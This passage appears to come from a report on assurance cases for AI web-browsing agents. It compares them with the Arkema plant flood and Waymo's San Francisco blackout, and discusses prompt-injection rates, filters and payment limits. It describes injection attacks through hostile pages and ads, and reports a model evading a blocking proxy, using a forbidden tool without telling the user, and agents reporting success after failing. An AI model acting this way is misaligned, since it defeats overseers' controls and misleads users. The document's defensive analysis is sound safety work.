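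Arkema had halted production on 25 August, before the flooding, but the plant was not safe because the stored peroxides still needed cooling.

Monitoring also fell short. The six trailers on higher ground had not ignited, and their refrigeration was probably still working. But their sensors measured the temperature of the air rather than the peroxides, and nobody could safely open a trailer to check. The crews burned the trailers because they could not confirm that the peroxides were stable.

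The CSB told the plant to reduce its flood risk as far as reasonably practicable and to make its flood safeguards independent. It told Arkema to check its hazardous sites periodically for exposure to extreme weather and make sure critical safeguards such as backup power would work in such weather. It also asked an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, to write guidance that treats flood maps as safety information.

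### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice and waits for the answer. The power cut caused so many requests that answers came late, and cars sat at intersections that were already congested.

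The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages. Only about 800 cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once, but some accounts misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The stops lasted two minutes or more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation.

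The requests piled up because they all had the same cause. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. About 30 cars would then need help at once, and chance alone would almost never push that number past 70. But a power cut that made one in ten of 800 cars request help at the same moment would add 80 requests. These rates are invented, and Waymo says it can bring in more assistants when demand rises, but the example shows how a system with plenty of spare capacity on a normal day can fail within minutes.

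Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request made sense for the individual car. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another, which is hard to sort out if the operator treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

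Waymo kept its service running at first because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Eventually Waymo instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo has since updated its whole fleet to receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark intersections more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures, gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems. But at the hearing it would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or its ratio of remote staff to cars. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether the changes would be enough in an earthquake. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)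 that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with one.

### Leaving the operational design domain

An automated vehicle must operate only in the conditions it was designed for, which are called its operational design domain. The domain may specify types of road, speeds, weather and lighting. The car or its operator must notice when conditions fall outside the domain, and the car must then stop safely, for example by parking at the kerb.

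Waymo said its cars could handle a dark traffic light. The company had not prepared for hundreds of cars meeting dark lights at once while relying on the same remote staff, and no single car could detect that situation from its own sensors. An operating domain defined for one car misses conditions that arise only across a fleet. Stopping is not always safe either, since a car waiting in a traffic lane may block an ambulance.

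On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused service after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused service before the next storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). With a forecast, an operator can keep cars in the depot when conditions are about to fall outside their domain, which is much better than having them stop on a flooded street.

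A regulator can also narrow the domain. That same month, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo had already recalled its software over the summer to improve how the cars handled construction and emergency road closures (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026), but that was evidently not enough.

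The international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses hazards that arise when nothing is broken, because the specification was incomplete or the system did not perform well enough. The backlog in San Francisco fits this description, and the standard's scope includes remote assistance. The software company Ansys explains that the standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test a known hazard and then change the design or restrict what the car may do. They can't write a test for a hazard nobody has thought of, so they search for new ones, for example by driving on many kinds of road, and estimate how much risk remains. They continue this work after release because some hazards appear only in use.

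The calculation for Anthropic's 129 scenarios can help with that estimate. If cars drive three million miles without meeting a new kind of hazard, the rate of new kinds is probably below one per million miles. This holds only if future roads resemble the ones already driven.

The standard expressly excludes cybersecurity threats, so an equivalent for browsing agents would leave out the hostile hotel review but cover a redesigned booking page, an outdated parking fee and a joke about the model's surname.

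### Flood records and attack records

Both industries describe the surroundings, set limits, watch for conditions outside those limits, stop safely when such conditions occur, and change the design after an accident. A company with a browsing agent can try to do the same.

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in every million, and an operator can put that rate into the flood formula, as a plant does with its flood records. Agents that read 100,000 random pages would have about a 55% chance of meeting at least one injection. A plant would take 80 years to reach the same chance of a 100-year flood, but a large company's agents might read 100,000 pages in a day. Operators therefore see rare events much sooner on the web and have more experience to learn from.

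The comparison with floods fails for attacks because blocking an attack gives the attacker a reason to write a different one, whereas raising a generator by three feet does not make the next flood higher. The automated attacker that rarely beat Opus 5 in July's coding tests succeeded in most of its attempts after retraining, and nobody could have predicted that from a record of earlier attacks. An operator can still choose a design-basis attack, such as ten attempts by a professional, and test the agent against it, but nobody can say that a worse attack will come only once in a hundred years.

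Records are more useful for changes that aren't aimed at the agent. Shops won't redesign their pages faster just because an agent gets better at using them, so an operator can plan maintenance around the rate at which Xue and colleagues' test tasks went out of date.

### Limits and independent safeguards

An operating domain could limit the hotel-booking agent to three booking sites and rooms under £200 a night. Limits on places work less well for agents than for cars, because a list of permitted sites controls where the agent goes but not what it reads there. A street on Waymo's map may flood, but it usually stays much the same, whereas a permitted booking site can show the agent a stranger's new review on every visit.

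The chemical industry's rule about credit helps explain why limits on actions hold up better. Here, the hostile page corresponds to the flood. The bank's £200 limit earns full credit because nothing on a page can alter it. Anthropic's check on incoming pages earns less because it reads the hostile text. An engineer who treated several such checks as independent would risk repeating the mistake at Crosby, where safeguards that looked separate on paper were all exposed to the same flood.

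### Noticing that something is wrong

The cars in San Francisco detected that the traffic lights were dark and requested assistance. A browsing agent may have no such cue, because a hostile page can look ordinary, as the fake documentation site did. The agent can therefore leave its operating domain without any sign that it has, and a rule that it must stop when it does so will not be triggered.

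Some changes are easier to detect. A program can identify a new field in a booking form or a payment to an unfamiliar company. But the operator has to measure the right thing, and the air sensors in Arkema's trailers did not. Counting the bookings an agent reports has the same weakness, because agents often report success after failing.

Harvey flooded one region and the power cut affected one city, but a harmful web page can reach agents everywhere at once. Copies of an agent share the same weights, so an injection that works on one will probably work on many others, and an advertisement carrying it could reach thousands of them in an hour. If a company runs 500 copies, their chances of resisting the attack are not independent. But a developer who finds the attack can also update every copy at once, as Waymo did with its fleet.

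### Stopping, and keeping a record

A browsing agent can often stop with almost no harm done. If the booking agent gives up, an employee has to book a room by hand. The agent doesn't need somewhere to park, as a car does, and nothing overheats while it waits, as it might in a chemical plant. This is probably its greatest advantage over both, and it means an operator can set the agent to stop on weak evidence.

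There are exceptions. An agent that stops after cancelling one hotel and before booking another would leave a traveller without a room, so it should make the new booking first. Requests for help can also pile up. If a popular site changes its payment page, every copy of the agent may ask a person for approval on the same morning. The delay would not block an ambulance, as stopped driverless cars can, but people working through the queue may start approving requests without reading them. An attacker could cause such a queue deliberately, with pages that look just suspicious enough to make agents stop.

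An agent's operator can also keep much better evidence of what happened. CSB had to piece together Crosby's flood history from gauges, maps and what employees remembered. The software around an agent can save every page and screenshot exactly as the model received it, along with every action. Engineers can then replay the page to the same model a hundred times to measure how often it fails, and check whether a new version does better. The operator would have to protect these recordings, because they would include passport numbers and other private details.

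Waymo's fix for power cuts should help in the next one, because dark traffic lights don't adapt to the fix. Other conditions still caused trouble in 2026, including construction zones, floods and the Fourth of July, when gridlock involving Waymo's cars led the mayor to ask for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). With enough driving, a developer can hope to find most of the hazards that matter. On the web, however, attackers keep adding new hazards, and some will have studied the latest fix.

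Recordings are also useful only to people who see them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many stoppages there had been, calling the number a trade secret. If the developer of a browsing agent similarly withheld information about a page that had hijacked the agent, other companies using the same model would have to discover the attack for themselves.

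## Whether the live web can fall inside an assurance boundary

The company with the hotel-booking agent must decide what to claim in its safety case about web pages it neither writes nor controls. It can leave the web outside the assurance boundary and claim only that the agent behaves safely on pages like those in its tests. It can include the web, provided someone keeps measuring it. Or it can draw the boundary at two points, where page text reaches the model and where the agent's actions leave the company's software. Work on safety cases for AI includes versions of all three, mostly written for other kinds of agents.

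### Leaving the web outside

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that share a workplace with people. The case covers the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, the monitoring of its code, and changes to the robots that would limit the harm from bad code. It lists the internet and the underlying model, as Google supplies it, among the things it relies on but does not assure.

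A company that makes no claims about pages nobody has written yet is being honest, because it has no evidence about them. Suppliers of parts do something similar. Barrett and colleagues point to the railways, where a supplier states the conditions under which its safety claim holds and the buyer has to meet them. The developer of a browsing agent could state that professional attackers failed in all 129 of its test scenarios, and leave the operator to judge whether its own pages are similar to those in the tests.

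Nobody can say what makes a live page "similar" to the test pages. If a supplier's assurance holds only within a temperature range, the buyer can check the temperature with a thermometer. But a hotel review posted tonight may match the test pages in length, layout and language and still contain a new kind of attack, which the operator would discover only from what the agent did next.

Barrett and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Google DeepMind had argued that scheming could not cause severe harm inside Google, but that argument depended on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. Similarly, someone who buys a browsing agent does not get the web pages that the developer tested it on.

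A defender can reply that writing an assumption down at least makes someone accountable for it. Barrett and colleagues borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is untrue but true enough for the decision, and they want every case to list and justify its own. "The web resembles our test pages" would be one. RobotCorp's claim also lasts only three months, which limits how outdated its assumptions can get. But Khodayari and colleagues found that about a third of known injections disappear from the web in that time, and new ones presumably appear.

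Leaving the live web outside the assurance boundary suits a developer, who can't know where customers will send the agent. It is much less useful to an operator, who has to decide whether to let the agent visit a particular set of sites.

### Bringing the web inside as a monitored profile

An operator can make a claim about the real web if it states the conditions under which the claim holds and keeps checking them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an earlier review by Barrett and others, takes a similar approach. It calls for "validity boundaries", explicit conditions beyond which a safety case no longer holds, and a list of events that require reassessment, including new threat intelligence. Without these, it warns, even a well-built case "degrades silently" as the system and its environment change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case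 Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise argues that assurance must account for changes in context that materially alter the risks.

Neither work proposes limits for web pages, but an operator could write some. The booking agent's case might hold only while all of these are true (the numbers are invented):

- At most one in 100,000 of the pages that the agent reads is hostile.
- At least 95% of each morning's trial searches succeed on every booking site.
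- The model gets at least 90% of a monthly set of questions about recently changed facts right.

If a measure crosses its limit, the company suspends the agent or narrows its tasks.

The second and third limits should work well, because a hotel that moves the calendar on its site is not trying to hide the change from the company's tests. The main weakness is the delay between checks. An AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, which Barrett and colleagues list as a serious and unresolved objection to part of their own case.

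The limit on hostile pages is much weaker, because attackers decide both how many pages to write and how to disguise them. Suppose the agents meet 100 hostile pages in May and the company's filter flags 90 of them. In June they meet 150, and half of those use a new trick that the filter never catches. The filter flags 90% of the other 75, or about 68. The company's chart shows about a quarter fewer hostile pages than in May, even though the number that got past the filter has risen from 10 to about 82.

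*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and a managed change process, and concludes that cases for AI must become more dynamic and more alert to adversaries. For a browsing agent, that could mean planting harmless imitations of attacks among the pages it reads, and rescanning saved pages whenever a better filter arrives. The planted pages test how well the filter catches tricks the company already knows. Rescanning can find some of the tricks it didn't know, but only after the agent has read the pages. The company might learn in September that it had exceeded its limit in June, without yet knowing whether it was exceeding it in September.

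### An illustrative claim: ten million pages a month

Suppose a travel company with many agents wants to claim that hostile pages will take over an agent no more than two or three times a month. The claim is illustrative, as are the traffic and the share of hostile pages. The calculation is

*expected takeovers = pages read × share of pages that are hostile × success rate per hostile page*

The agents read 10 million pages a month, and one in 100,000 is hostile, slightly more than the eight per million that Khodayari and colleagues found in a public archive. The agents therefore encounter 100 hostile pages a month. The company uses an attack success rate of 2.3%, the upper bound from Anthropic's 129 scenarios without a failure, which gives at most 2.3 expected takeovers a month. The table shows the effect of changing one input.

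| Assumption | Encounters | Success rate | Expected takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | At most 2.3% | At most 2.3 |
| Hostile pages become 32% more common | 132 | At most 2.3% | At most 3.0 |
| Attacks succeed as often as they did against Opus 4.8 without safeguards | 100 | 31.5% | About 32 |
| A hostile advertisement also appears on one page in 1,000 | About 10,100 | At most 2.3% | At most about 230 |

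Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months. That rise alone hardly matters. A new technique that defeated the safeguards, or an attacker who got an advertisement onto popular sites, would matter far more. These changes may also happen together, since other attackers copy a technique that works. A 32% rise from 100 hostile pages, combined with the 31.5% success rate, gives about 42 takeovers.

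The true number could also exceed the "at most" figure. The 2.3% is a 95% bound that applies only to attacks like those in the test. The result is also an average over many months, so some months would be above it even if all the inputs were right.

The company can count the pages from its logs. It can also measure the success rate again at any time. The result applies only to the attacks it has that day, but someone else can repeat the test. Nobody can verify the share of hostile pages, because the public counts cover different pages from those the company's agents open, and the company's own count leaves out whatever its filter misses.

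A second filter would help a little in estimating the number of hostile pages. Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If one filter flags 60 pages, another flags 50, and 40 are on both lists, the same method gives an estimate of 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75 hostile pages. That is five more than the two filters found between them. But the method assumes that the filters miss pages independently. Pages that attackers write to look ordinary tend to get past both filters, so the estimate will be too low.

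### Limits on what comes in and what goes out

Some claims can be supported without knowing the share of hostile pages or how often they succeed. Suppose the bank will pay only three named booking companies from the agent's card, and only up to a fixed monthly total. A hijacked agent then can't pay a stranger, however many hostile pages it meets. The £200 limit on each payment isn't enough, because a hijacked agent could make fifty payments of £199. The information-flow designs apply the same idea to data by having ordinary software decide where a passport number may go.

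Government agencies give similar advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs, limiting it to a strict list of network addresses where possible, and sending its traffic through a monitored gateway. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also called for sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment) and tight access controls, according to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

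*Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises guidance that the American agencies issued in May with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature. This advice is the best argument for fixed limits, because they don't require anyone to predict what a model will do.

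Anthropic's auto mode can't support as firm a claim as the bank's payee list can, because its checks depend on interpreting what a page or an action means.

A limit on web access has to hold against the agent as well as against the pages it visits. While monitoring its own use of Claude Opus 5 and earlier versions of it, Anthropic saw the model try several times to get around a network proxy that blocked certain websites during evaluations, using mirror sites, other proxies and altered web addresses. On another occasion, after its normal browsing tool failed, the model fetched a page with a command-line tool, which its instructions clearly ruled out, and did not tell the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In each case the model was trying to finish an assigned task, and no hostile page was involved.

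An agent can disregard a limit written into its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in how their controls are set up. A list of approved payees held by the bank is a good control partly because the agent has no access to the bank's computers. If the list is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent might soon change it.

The more serious objection is that an agent can do harm without doing anything forbidden. It may book a room in the wrong town with a permitted company, or tell an employee that a booking is refundable because it relied on an old page. Software can hold back some mistaken actions, for example by requiring the employee's approval before a non-refundable booking. But a wrong answer does harm when the employee believes it, with no further action to hold back, so stopping it beforehand would require another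 judgement about whether it is true.

Someone who favours fixed limits can accept this and make a narrower claim, such as "the agent cannot pay a stranger". That claim will still be true next month if the bank's settings haven't changed. The company then needs a different kind of claim for the agent's answers.

### Which claim suits which hazard

Nothing forces an operator to treat every hazard in the same way.

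| Hazard | Treatment of the web | What the company could claim | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments | Limits on what goes out | The card can't pay anyone outside the list or exceed the monthly total | Bad bookings with companies on the list |
| Failed tasks | Monitored profile | Trial searches succeed at least 95% of the time, and staff check reported bookings against the hotel's confirmation | Failures between checks |
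| Wrong answers | Monitored profile for outdated facts; outside the case for invented ones | The model knows at least 90% of a sample of recent changes | False facts on pages that look sound |
| Odd self-descriptions | Outside the case | The developer tested the model on mock news stories about itself | Whatever people write about it next |

Payments get the strictest treatment because they are hard to reverse and software can recognise them. Passport numbers belong in the same row if the company's software enters them on the hotel's form and the model never receives them. The claim in the booking agent's original safety case then becomes a statement about the software, which engineers can check, rather than a prediction about the model's behaviour.

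Errors in an agent's descriptions of itself are usually the least serious. An agent that gives itself a strange surname is embarrassing but does a traveller no harm, so monitoring the web for jokes about the agent would be a poor use of money. But if an employee relies on what the agent says about its own safety, a wrong reply should be treated like any other wrong answer.

### When to check again although nobody changed the system

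In the RobotCorp case, a new model version is not allowed to add code to the product until someone revalidates the case. The booking agent needs a similar rule for events outside the company. The table lists some events this rule could cover, each with a signal the company can observe and a person who has to act on it.

| Event | Signal | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes an attack that works on similar agents | A security bulletin or a notice from the developer | The developer's security team |
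| The share of pages that the filter flags jumps or drops | A weekly count, compared with results on planted pages | The operator's head of security |
| A booking site changes its form | A failed morning search, or a field that the software has not seen before | The engineer who maintains the agent |
| A permitted site starts to carry strangers' reviews or advertisements | New outside addresses in the saved pages | The manager who approved the site |
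| The model's knowledge falls too far behind | Wrong answers to the monthly questions about recent changes | Whoever chooses the model version |
| The model, or an older one with the same name, is in the news | New answers to a fixed set of questions about itself | The developer's product team |
| Staff use the agent far more, or for new tasks | Pages read per month, and unfamiliar kinds of request | The manager of the service |

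The list includes a drop in flagged pages because, as in the June example, it can mean attackers have found a way past the filter. It also includes growth in use because ten times as many pages bring ten times as many encounters, even when every rate stays the same.

The owners named here are suggestions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, says the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still need clarifying. Until they are clarified, the contract between the developer and the operator should specify who is responsible for what. Otherwise each may assume that the other is watching for new attacks.

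The company can keep part of the service running during revalidation. It can withdraw the agent's card, let the agent keep searching for hotels, and replay saved pages to see whether the event affects any of its claims. If a form has been redesigned, the company needs to test that form, but after a published attack it needs to test the model and its safeguards, which takes longer. The agent should not get the card back until these tests are finished.

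### Changed surroundings under the EU AI Act

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act requires a form of revalidation. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

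A hostile hotel review does not meet this definition, because it is not a change to the AI system. Schnurr's proposed categories of relevant change cover the model, the surrounding system (such as its tools and instructions), its safeguards, and the organisation that oversees it, but not the pages that the system reads.

Schnurr's closest example is a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk and another uses the estimates to decide when to warn of a patient's decline. If the first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, the second may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Schnurr leaves open how the concept of substantial modification should apply when risks come from several AI systems interacting. In the hospital, though, one AI system has changed, whereas no AI system changes when a council raises its parking fee. Under the wording of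 the Act, a change in the environment alone is very probably not a substantial modification.

A provider's response to a new attack might count as a substantial modification. Reconfiguring its page filter to stop the attack would change a safeguard, which is on Schnurr's list. The provider could therefore need a new assessment for the fix, even though the attack itself did not trigger one. It can reduce this risk by describing in the first assessment the kinds of filter update it expects to make and the limits it will keep to, since the definition excludes changes foreseen there. Under existing EU guidance on product rules, a provider also need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

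The Act's monitoring duties cover part of the gap. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. These include accuracy and robustness, so if a redesigned website halved an agent's success rate, the provider should notice and act even though nobody had modified the agent. This is in effect the monitored profile with legal force, and it has the same weakness, because the provider can't analyse attacks it hasn't detected.

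Most of this would not apply to the hotel-booking agent. The Act's high-risk uses include employment, education and law enforcement, but not booking rooms. An agent that read job applicants' websites and ranked the applicants would be covered. A general-purpose browsing agent is harder to classify. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses will count as intending them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the marketing suggests the system can be used for them.

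The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the postponed deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

### American standards work on agents

NIST's work on agents is extensive but mostly unfinished. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes planned security guidelines for both single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, in a Federal Register notice (2026). A month later it launched a programme to develop technical standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

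Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* describes the strand of that programme most relevant to an assurance case as methods for assessing agents' performance, resilience and security, and suggests that the results could influence what buyers demand from suppliers. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and receive authority to act. A bank would need to know this before it could apply a payee list to an agent and not to its owner.

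*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft published on 9 November, is the newest document. It classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, with a focus on agents, according to NIST (2026). Comments are open until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common language, so an operator can use it to describe the attacks that its safety case covers, but can't cite it as a test that the agent has passed.

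The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and a footnote counts a prompt injection as an instruction. This could make hijacked agents harder to count, since an agent that bypasses a network proxy on its own initiative could cause a control incident, while one that obeys a hostile hotel review would not. The distinction makes sense for studying whether models stay under control. But an operator often can't tell which of the two has happened until someone reads the page the agent saw, so it should record both in the same log.
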